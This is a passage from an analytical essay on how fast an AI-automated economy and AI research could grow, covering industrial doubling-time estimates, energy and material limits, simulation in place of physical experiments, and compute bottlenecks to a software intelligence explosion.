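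Binder does this for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, and adds robots and data centers to do people's work. The calculation keeps all the connections between industries that the critic of the graph argument pointed to. Consumer goods mostly drop out because other industries don't need them as inputs. Construction grows from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

The table shows how the maximum rate changes as costs and delays are added. It assumes factories run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with normal stops for maintenance.

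| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Waiting for buildings and equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

If factories kept their present hours, the economy would take about 18 months to double instead of 14, before allowing for consumption. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates that automated industry could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson commented on Binder's work.

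Labor is cheap in the calculation because a $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people earning $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. In Binder's table, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and having each worker need ten times as much computing cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. However, in his summary of the series, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. The estimate he uses for how much computing matches a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error is quite possible.

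### Copper, oil and chips

Copper shows how an economy might cope with a scarce material. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines means mining about that much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that by the time the economy was ten times its present size, ore would be so poor that each ton of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But aluminum is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminum wire that carries the same current has about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one and half the weight. Even without such substitutions, the extra equipment needed to mine metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

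Energy is a harder problem, because building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. In an all-electric economy, at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Both figures leave out construction delays. Four hours of storage is also too little for a reliable supply, as one reader objected and Binder agreed. His headline doubling time of about a year therefore depends on fossil fuels. Without them, he expects doubling times closer to two years.

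Readers also doubted that the chip industry could double every year. Binder, who comments on the forum as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He conceded that he had not looked into this in detail, and that the bottleneck might not be visible in his data because chipmaking is counted as part of a larger sector.

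That limitation applies to the whole calculation, because even 398 industries are a coarse summary of millions of products, and the tables treat all the products within an industry as interchangeable. If advanced chips need a lithography machine that only one firm can build, that bottleneck won't appear in the industry's average. Another reader suggested that ordinary chips would be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones, so producers could use those instead, with some loss of performance.

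### The first doubling

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder models the transition to that mix with a simpler table of 71 industries. In this model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then about two more to double again.

In this model, production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because rapid growth needs far more of them than the United States makes now. Energy production takes longer to double because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity elsewhere to divert into it, and because power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. With no construction delays, energy production would double in 2.4 years. With an average delay of six months and half of all income invested,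 it would take 4.3 years. With a delay of a year and only 30% of income invested, it would take 6.7 years.

Investing more than about 70% of income brings no further speedup, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for other uses would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and many are houses.

This model counts time from when AI can do all the work, and assumes that investors respond at once. In practice, they may hesitate, and there will probably be mistakes at early automated building sites. But industry may already have shifted a long way toward robots and machinery by the time full automation arrives.

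### Methods for an economy with cheap labor

So far, every industry in the calculation has kept its 2017 methods, with robots replacing people. Those methods suit an economy where labor is expensive. In an automated economy, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, while buildings and machinery would be scarce. Firms would then choose methods that use less capital, even if those methods need more labor, much as the theory of long-run substitution predicts. Binder expects this to make growth considerably faster. His central estimate, which includes only methods that firms use now or have used before, is a doubling time of four to eight months.

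He is most confident about the step that removes whatever exists only for human workers. Offices are the largest item, followed by the services that manage people. A mining company would not need to buy lunches or run a payroll, and an excavator would not need a cab. Some details are guesses. He cuts the cost of vehicles and process buildings by a uniform 10%, and calls his estimate for legal and accounting services crude.

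He also brings back old production methods. Since 1947, American firms have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per unit of output. With free labor, the maximum growth rate of the 1947 economy was more than twice that of the 2017 economy. When robots are cheap, an old steel mill that needs a lot of labor but uses less machinery per ton is a good choice.

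To see how much this matters, he has a computer program choose the cheapest recipe for each good from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 industries qualify, because many products, such as an accountant's work, changed too much over that period to compare. Choosing a recipe also means accepting its suppliers, so choosing a 1972 aluminum smelter means using 1972 construction and law firms. Comparisons are safest for goods measured in physical units, such as tons of metal or kilowatt-hours, and riskiest when they rely on dollar values adjusted for inflation. Even comparing tons of steel can mislead, since old mills may have needed less capital partly because they did less to control pollution.

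Shorter-lived equipment can also speed growth if it takes less to build. Suppose the machines in the earlier example took a fifth less machine time and steel, so that one machine could build 1.25 a year using 1.6 tons of steel each, but a fifth of them wore out annually instead of a tenth. In a stock of 100, the 60 machines that build other machines would then produce 75 a year and 20 would wear out, so the stock would grow by 55 instead of 50. In an economy that was not growing, these machines would be wasteful, because keeping 100 of them running would take 60% more machine time and steel. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the stock for most of its life.

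It is uncertain how far real equipment could go in this direction. Binder's limits for each type of capital are estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. He is also unsure how much of the gap between average and excellent factories better management would close. For the general shift toward labor, he uses a CES formula and warns against taking the results too seriously, because estimates of σ come from much smaller changes in wages.

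The table shows the results when he also shortens construction and delivery times as far as he thinks AI could.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing built or bought for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus old recipes for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Nothing for human workers, better management, shorter-lived equipment and a CES shift toward labor | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
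| Nothing for human workers, better management, shorter-lived equipment and old recipes for all 97 industries | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

The better-grounded steps cut the doubling time from about 12 months to 7, which is already within his central range. Reaching the faster end of that range depends on the uncertain steps.

The energy problem could undo much of this gain. Binder did not recalculate how running out of resources would affect the new mix of methods. In later work on energy, he takes an economy without anything built for people and replaces its fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels. The maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, a doubling time of 17 months, because the power sector takes more than a year and a half to produce as much as went into building it. Existing methods could therefore support a doubling time of four to eight months only if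 the economy kept burning fossil fuels or found a way to build solar power with far fewer inputs.

He thinks such a way exists. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. A panel made to last one year could be far thinner, and he estimates that a complete power system of this kind, with storage and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, could take about ten days to recover the energy used to build it. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at commercial scale, so it requires new technology as well as a new choice among old methods.

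### The limit that lags impose

Better methods bring smaller and smaller gains if new capital takes a long time to become useful. Let K be the stock of capital, a the amount of new capital that each unit makes in a year, and τ the lag before that new capital starts to work. The capital that comes into use today is what the smaller stock of τ years ago produced:

dK/dt = aK(t − τ)

If capital grows steadily at rate g, then K is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this on both sides and canceling e^(gt) gives

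g = a·e^(−gτ)

The economy grows by a factor of e^(gτ) during the lag, so the output of the older, smaller stock counts for less by the same factor. Faster growth increases this factor, so g rises much more slowly than a. The table gives the growth rate g for three values of a.

| a | No lag | Lag of 0.1 years | Lag of 0.25 years | Lag of 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
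| 20 | 20 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 22 | 11 | 6.8 |

With a lag of half a year, making capital ten times as productive raises the growth rate only from 1.13 to about 3.5 a year. The economy then doubles about every ten weeks, compared with every 13 days without the lag. The growth rate can keep rising without limit as methods improve, but each further tenfold improvement adds less than 2.3/τ to it, where τ is the lag in years.

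In this equation, a given percentage increase in a raises growth more than the same percentage cut in the lag when gτ is below 1, and less when gτ is above 1. At a = 20 with a half-year lag, growth is about 3.5 and gτ is about 1.75. Doubling a would raise growth to 4.4, while halving the lag would raise it to 5.3.

Binder's estimates are still in the range where better methods matter more. He estimates that the effective lag for a building is about half its construction time, because builders commit the materials gradually. A factory that takes six months to build therefore has an effective lag of three months, and gτ is between 0.25 and 0.5 at growth rates of 1 to 2 per year. Six months is close to the fastest construction time today. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

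His shorter lags assume robot crews that work day and night, extensive prefabrication, and no time at all for permits or other regulation. They still include delays that come from chemistry, biology or the need to test a process:

- Concrete hardens through a slow reaction with water. Precast pieces take about two weeks to cure.
- The heat-resistant linings of furnaces have to cure before use, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts.
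- A new chip plant has to make many batches before enough of its chips work. One batch of advanced chips now takes about 90 days.
- Cell cultures for some medicines take 30 to 60 days, and crops and trees need time to grow.

He keeps curing and cell culture at their present durations but cuts most manufacturing cycles to a third of their length, including the 90-day cycle for chips. Chip plants already run day and night, so round-the-clock work cannot explain the shorter chip cycle.

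Wood's calculations show how much one slow process can matter. His main estimate assumes that sawmills draw on forests that are already grown, an assumption that gets harder to maintain with each doubling. If he gives forestry a lag of one year, the growth rate in his calculations with old recipes changes by 0.15 to 0.45. Trees take much longer than a year to grow, but producers would presumably replace scarce wood with metal or plastic. The calculation allows little of this substitution, so it can exaggerate the harm from a single slow input. It can also miss bottlenecks hidden inside a sector.

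He also leaves out waiting lists. Customers may wait years for a transformer that takes three months to make, and he counts only the three months. Ignoring the wait is reasonable once an economy has settled into steady growth with enough capacity everywhere. But during the first few years, when everyone wants the same machines at once, waiting lists could be long.

### Full automation and what people value

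The calculation assumes that machines can do every task industry needs. It therefore gives little indication of how likely any of this is, as a reader noted when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

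Binder thinks a few tasks that AI cannot yet do would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. He expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by then. But an economy that doubles every year grows 20-fold in a little over four years, so AI would have only that long to master them. The freed workers would also need the skills for the remaining work, and a former accountant cannot quickly learn to repair chipmaking equipment.

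Even with full automation, factories could keep doubling their output while consumers benefited less from each doubling. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell stresses that real GDP is not a quantity. Statisticians calculate its growth roughly by weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on personal services that cannot expand. Doubling the supply of goods then raises real consumption by about 41%. If goods later become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, another doubling adds only about 7%.

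Output could grow a great deal just to meet ordinary demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least three to four doublings. One reader of the series asked who would want a new car every other day, and others answered that governments in an arms race can absorb almost any amount of hardware.

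## Replacing physical experiments with simulation

Engineers usually have to test a new method before anyone can rely on it, and extra workers or robots do little to shorten a test that has to run for months. Sometimes engineers can compute the result instead, which routes around the bottleneck if a design or discovery then needs fewer physical experiments.

A simulation can work out the consequences of known laws, as when a program uses the laws of motion to predict an eclipse. It can also interpolate, learning a pattern from past measurements and filling in values between them. Many simulations do both. For example, programs that compute airflow start from the equations of fluid motion, but most add a fitted approximation for turbulence, because following every small eddy around an airliner would take far too much computing.

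Suppose an engineer needs to know an airplane's drag to within 1%. The computed drag can be wrong because the model misstates some of the physics, or because the computer solves the model's equations only approximately. She can skip the measurement if

model error + computing error ≤ 1%

Better theory or more data reduces the model error, while a finer calculation, which needs more computing power, reduces the computing error. She can estimate the computing error by refining the calculation and seeing whether the answer changes, but to find the model error she needs measurements of similar airplanes. Replacing an experiment with a simulation therefore requires an adequate model, enough computing power and measurements to check the results against.

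How accurate a simulation must be depends on the question. A simulation with a 5% error can't settle which of two designs has less drag if they differ by 1%, but it can rule out a design that is 20% worse. Extra accuracy helps little in the chaotic systems on Amodei's list. If an error in the starting data doubles every day, making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends a useful forecast by only about ten days.

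### Nuclear weapons after 1992

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in September 1992. The next year, Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to judge without nuclear tests whether the existing weapons still worked. Scientists at the weapons laboratories built new simulations and checked them against records of the old tests. They also take some weapons apart every year to look for signs of aging, and they run new laboratory experiments on materials and components.

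In the mid-1990s, the government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the program. By 2024, the budget that covers it had grown to about $19 billion, although much of that paid for refurbishing weapons and rebuilding factories. Over the same period, the speed of the laboratories' fastest computer rose from about a trillion calculations per second to more than a million trillion.

One of the new experimental sites is the National Ignition Facility in California, a giant laser that cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009, years late. Simulations had suggested that it would ignite fusion fuel by 2012. It first did so in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and redesign. The simulations were based on the known laws of physics and ran on some of the world's best computers, but they were still badly wrong about conditions that nobody had yet produced in a laboratory.

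A 2012 review by the National Research Council concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without explosive tests as long as it kept funding the work. But the program had an unusually good starting point, because it had data from more than a thousand tests and only had to assess designs that had already been tested. Its overall predictions remain unchecked, because checking them would require a full explosive test. The government also needed many other kinds of experiments to replace the explosive tests.

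### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to design its 767 airliner around 1980. For the 787, 25 years later, it tested 11, according to Garrett (2006), in *Testimony of Michael Garrett*, a Boeing director's statement to a US Senate subcommittee. The company's counts vary, but all of them imply a large reduction. Boeing (2003) gave a figure of more than 50 for the 767. Douglas Ball, a chief engineer at the company, gave a figure of 11 for the 787 in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008) and seven in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009).

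Total wind tunnel testing fell much less, by about half, according to Ball. Boeing (2004) planned more than 15,000 hours of it for the 787, which is over 20 months of testing day and night. Engineers used tunnels to choose the wing's shape, but they also had to measure how the airplane behaves with its flaps out, with ice on the wings or with a failed control. *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* (Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, 2016) reports that manufacturers now test very few wings, but that a new wing still occupies a tunnel around the clock for about a year. Simulation greatly reduced the testing needed to choose a wing's shape, and the other tests then determined how long testing took.

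The wing's cruising shape is the easiest part to compute. At cruising speed, air flows smoothly over the wing, and friction matters only in a thin layer near the surface, so fairly simple equations work well. When the flaps are out or the wing is close to stalling, the air breaks away from the surface and the swirling wake hits other parts of the airplane. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, who both worked at Boeing, describe cases where the same program gives different values for lift depending on where the calculation starts. They don't think unlimited computing power would solve all of these problems.

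Cost is a separate obstacle to replacing wind tunnels with simulation. A tunnel test is expensive to set up, but each additional reading is cheap, so tunnels cost less than simulation when engineers need hundreds of readings. Better algorithms can make simulation much cheaper. OLCF's *Boeing Uses Jaguar to Validate Aircraft Modeling Applications* (2011) estimates that computing separated airflow accurately would take about 10²¹ grid points if they were spread in a fixed pattern, but only 10⁷ or 10⁸ if the program moved points to where the flow was complicated.

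Simulations of these difficult flows have since improved. At a 2022 workshop, several groups accurately predicted the maximum lift of an airplane with its flaps extended, according to Aerospace America, although they relied on a wind tunnel in Britain to check their predictions. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,800 simulations of such an airplane, each with 300 to 500 million grid cells. The simulated lift and drag agreed reasonably well with tunnel measurements of one landing configuration. But *NASA High Lift Common Research Model (CRM-HL) Wind Tunnel Tests* (Winski, 2025) states that predicting maximum lift still requires tunnel data for comparison.

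Wind tunnels remain in demand. In August 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that the German-Dutch Wind Tunnels were running one of their main tunnels close to full capacity and turning customers away. One of their directors recalled that forty years ago people expected computers to replace wind tunnels within a few years. Much of the recent growth is military, but he also said that engineers are proposing unusual aircraft shapes for which nobody has yet validated the simulations. Computation may be partly responsible for this demand. Garrett describes a wing for very short runways that engineers needed computation to design and then tested in a NASA tunnel.

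Boeing took 25 years and a lot of computing to reduce its wind tunnel testing. Its computing capacity grew almost 90-fold between 1996 and 2005 alone. If testing per new airplane halved in 25 years, it fell by less than 3% a year. AI could speed up the decline by writing better simulation software and by setting up the calculations, which engineers still did largely by hand in 2016, but it could do less about the missing measurements.

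### What AlphaFold did to laboratory work

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape helps determine what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited about 130,000 different protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Replacing those structures at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion.

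Google DeepMind trained its AI system AlphaFold2 on this archive. The system also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences in other species, because amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. Since 1994, a regular competition has tested predicted structures against experimental ones that are not yet public. The winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 through 2016, then rose to nearly 60 in 2018 and nearly 90 in 2020 (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). The organizers had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

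DeepMind published 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. Determining that many by experiment would cost about $20 trillion at $100,000 each, so most of the predictions did not replace experiments that anyone would have done.

Hill and Stein find that laboratories still determine protein structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold. Scientists use its predictions to help with their experiments. Turning X-ray measurements into a structure is easier with a similar structure as a starting point, and AlphaFold provides one for nearly any protein. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the probability that researchers used such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. By the end of the study period, more than half of these structures relied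 on an AlphaFold prediction.

The steady number of experiments doesn't prove that all of them are still necessary. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists, many of whom have tenure, may prefer to continue the work they trained for. Their data on experiments end in early 2024, and laboratories may not have finished adjusting by then.

AlphaFold affected which proteins people study. Basic research on proteins without a previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Part of that difference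 probably reflects who uses AlphaFold2, since one study finds that highly productive biologists were more likely to adopt it.

Drug research has not changed in the same way. Hill and Stein look at published experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug. They see no shift toward the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the predictions came out. The estimate is noisy and leaves out much of what drug companies do privately. But a delay is plausible, because researchers choosing a drug target need to know a protein's role in a disease as well as its shape, and finding that role takes more experiments. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* also finds only a moderate and mixed effect on patents and clinical research.

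### Predicting how cells respond

Drug researchers would benefit more from a model that could predict how a cell responds when they switch a gene on or off. With 20,000 genes, testing every pair would take about 200 million experiments. The laws of chemistry apply inside a cell, but simulating all of its molecules would take too much computing power, so researchers instead train models, often called virtual cells, on laboratory data.

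Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. The data for one test came from experiments that had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all of the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the rest. The simple rule just adds the two separate effects:

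effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

None of the deep-learning models predicted the cells' response more accurately than a rule that adds the two genes' separate effects. This rule cannot predict an interaction, in which two genes together do more or less than that sum. Interactions are a main reason to test genes in pairs, so a useful model would have to find them. Slides from an EMBL (2025) workshop report that every model was worse at identifying interactions than a rule that always predicts no change.

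That rule doesn't account for interactions either. Its predictions differ most from those of the additive rule where the separate effects are large, and large effects often don't add up fully, so it probably identifies some interactions by accident. A simple linear model matched or outperformed the deep-learning models at predicting the effect of a single gene that was not in the training data.

Some researchers blame the scoring. According to *Diversity by Design* (2025), the average of all altered cells, used as the prediction whichever gene was changed, outscores most deep-learning models on common measures. Most genes barely react to any one change, so a model can score well on average error while missing the few that do. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, uses 14 datasets to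 test whether each of 13 measures can distinguish a very good prediction from an uninformative one. On the measures that pass, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change rule and the linear model, and in some cases the additive rule.

These better results come mainly from changes in how people score the models, so they are weak evidence that the models have improved. The criticism of the old measures is still fair. But an average that ignores the gene is a low standard to beat, and beating the additive rule only in some cases does not let a laboratory skip its experiments. Models released since then may do better.

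### Choosing better experiments

A model that is too inaccurate to replace experiments can still help choose which ones to run. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate compounds work. A laboratory that tests them in random order will need about 91 tests on average to find one that works. If a model picks out 100 compounds, five of which work, the laboratory will need only about 17, even though 95 of the model's choices don't work. The laboratory still tests each compound before anyone relies on it.

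AlphaFold has helped in this way too. Hill and Stein describe a laboratory that had found a protein on zebrafish eggs essential for fertilization, but did not know how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's structure for another protein, whose role in reproduction was unknown, led the researchers to suspect that three sperm proteins act together. They then confirmed this with experiments.

Automated laboratories combine this kind of selection with robots that do the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a study with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that used the AI model GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The cost of ingredients fell from $698 per gram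 of protein, the best earlier result, to $422.

The result covers one protein and one production system, and people still prepared and loaded the ingredients. No human expert or standard optimization program had the same 36,000 tries, so it is hard to know how much of the saving came from the model's choices and how much from the number of tests. The robots mostly supplied more experiments. Automating the scarce task in this way relieves the bottleneck, and it works best where tests are quick, cheap and easy to measure.

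Automation can also produce results faster than anyone can check them properly. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who reexamined the data argued that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

### When the answer lies outside the data

Skeptics of simulation argue that the most valuable discoveries are the least predictable. A program built on known laws cannot reveal an unknown law, and a program that learns from data may fail in cases its data don't cover.

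Ashton and colleagues measured this kind of failure. They trained two AI models on their airflow simulations to estimate the airflow without running a full simulation. The table shows the average error in predicted surface pressure. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air.

| What the models had to predict | Error, model 1 | Error, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases similar to the training data | 4.5% | 5.2% |
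| New arrangements of flaps and slats | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Flaps and slats at angles outside the training range | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Angles of attack outside the training range | 48.8% | 66.4% |

The models predicted well at unfamiliar flap settings, where the air behaved much as it did in the training data, but failed at unfamiliar angles of attack, where the type of flow changed. For lift at the new angles, both models did worse than guessing the average every time. It is hard to know in advance whether a new design will change the type of flow.

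The usual reply is that researchers need only a few measurements in the right places, not data everywhere. In a separate test at a fixed angle of attack of 22°, the steepest in the dataset, the two models were off by about 12%. That error is much larger than at gentler angles, but far smaller than at angles absent from their training data. AlphaFold also supports the reply, because it predicts many proteins accurately even when the archive has nothing similar. Its designers used related sequences from other species, which were cheap to obtain and available for almost every protein.

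The reply works only if researchers can tell where their model is unreliable. One method is to train several models on the same data and make the next measurement where their predictions disagree most. This finds cases where the data do not determine the answer. It misses mistakes that all the models share, which could occur if an unknown effect appears only under conditions that nobody has tested. Occasional experiments where the models agree would help to catch such mistakes, though many would only confirm the predictions.

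Running fewer experiments doesn't make each one shorter. Suppose a project needs 20 month-long experiments in sequence, and a better model reduces that number to four. The project then takes at least four months instead of at least 20, however quickly AI analyzes the results.

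## Getting more AI research from a fixed amount of computing power

In AI research, experiments run on computers, so the scarce input is computing power ("compute") rather than laboratory time. Testing an idea for training language models better usually requires training a model. AI systems that did researchers' work would come up with far more ideas, but they would not add any chips to test them on. If progress depends on these experiments, the supply of chips limits how much even an unlimited number of brilliant AI systems could speed it up.

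The main objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate with no added hardware, is that a fixed amount of computing power would limit progress. Skeptics accept that researchers could use their chips more efficiently at first. But they argue that these gains end once every experiment uses as little computing power as possible, while each advance takes more experiments than the last because the easy ideas have already been found.

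Experiments use most of the compute that goes into developing AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest was experimental compute, which in that estimate means any training that did not directly shape a released model.

### The sixfold limit

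Epoch AI put the objection in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but as an example it used 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, it argued, a software explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson, in his note for Forethought, could not tell how Epoch reached the tenfold figure, so he reconstructed the argument with the ceiling formula. With equal weights on labor and compute, the formula limits progress to about six times today's pace.

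Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year, without more hardware. One common estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a gain that large would normally take about ten and a half years. Achieving it in one year would require research to average more than ten times its present pace, which is impossible if the speed-up is limited to sixfold. But a more recent estimate is that efficiency now grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold speed-up would be enough, which is just within the limit, provided that ideas did not get harder to find.

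### What the manufacturing figure leaves out

Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. One of his reasons is that the estimates come from small changes in the mix of inputs. That is a reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. If so, better staff alone would reach the maximum speed-up that the manufacturing figure allows, without the company hiring anyone. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a formula that only counts workers is a poor guide to the effect of AI that thinks better than people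 do.

Davidson also appeals to Jones's theory that σ is higher in the long run, when producers have had time to find new methods. A factory may need years to reorganize, but he thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. They could quickly rewrite code that wastes chip time or stop unpromising experiments early. Other changes would take longer, because the researchers would have to run experiments to find out which methods that use less computing power still give reliable answers, and those experiments would use some of the scarce computing power.

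In an extreme example that Davidson credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, infinitely many AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so thought replaces compute entirely. Davidson grants that this is not feasible in practice. It would also take more compute than running the network normally, because AI researchers themselves run on chips, and a chip needs far less computation to do arithmetic directly than to run a model that reasons through it. The AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same hardware. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

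Davidson's last objection to the manufacturing figure is that its implications are hard to believe. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they could speed it up less than thirtyfold. He concludes from this that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. His plausibility judgments are based on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, not on measurements. A skeptic who finds a sixfold limit believable can keep the lower σ from manufacturing, and Davidson says this position is worth exploring.

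### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Compute matters to researchers only because experiments use it, and better algorithms can reduce the amount each experiment needs. Suppose a laboratory's chips can support 1,000 AI researchers and 100 experiments a week. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can support 2,000 researchers and 200 experiments a week on models of the same ability. Both inputs double, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other.

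The equation that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use for AI research shows how much this matters:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is cognitive labor, and F combines K and L using a CES formula. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, λ accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once, and θ is a constant.

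If better algorithms only add AI researchers, L grows and K stays fixed. If σ is also below 1, F has a ceiling, and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. If better algorithms raise both inputs, F grows in proportion to A, and an explosion needs only φ + λ above 1, whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu call the evidence on this condition imperfect and mixed, but think it possible that AI research meets it.

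The result changes if useful experiments have to be a certain size relative to the company's largest model. Suppose each experiment must use 1% as much compute as the largest training run. More efficient algorithms make the largest model better, but if training it still takes the same amount of compute, each experiment also needs as much as before. The laboratory in the example would have 2,000 AI researchers but could still run only 100 experiments a week.

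Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the company's compute. He also argues that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He later guessed that the number of these experiments a single laboratory could run had fallen only a little, or not at all.

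This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of researchers was growing quickly. Whitfill and Wu estimate that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Extra people can make up for a modest shortage of experiments even when σ is well below 1. The ceiling would appear only with far more researchers per experiment than there are now.

### Learning about large models from small ones

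If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful tests on the same chips. This raises the limit on progress but does not remove it. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To keep avoiding the bottleneck, AI would have to learn from ever smaller experiments as it improved.

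The history of algorithms gives some reason for doubt. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without certain innovations, then extrapolated the results to the compute of today's largest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed only about 2.6.

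A researcher who tested those changes at one small size would therefore have missed most of their value. Testing at several small sizes can show that a benefit is growing, but someone still has to check whether the trend continues. If the best algorithms help only at larger scales, AI researchers working with fixed hardware may also invent methods that their company can't use until it has more compute for training. In one extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once they have advanced beyond what the available training compute can exploit.

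### Several routes or several links

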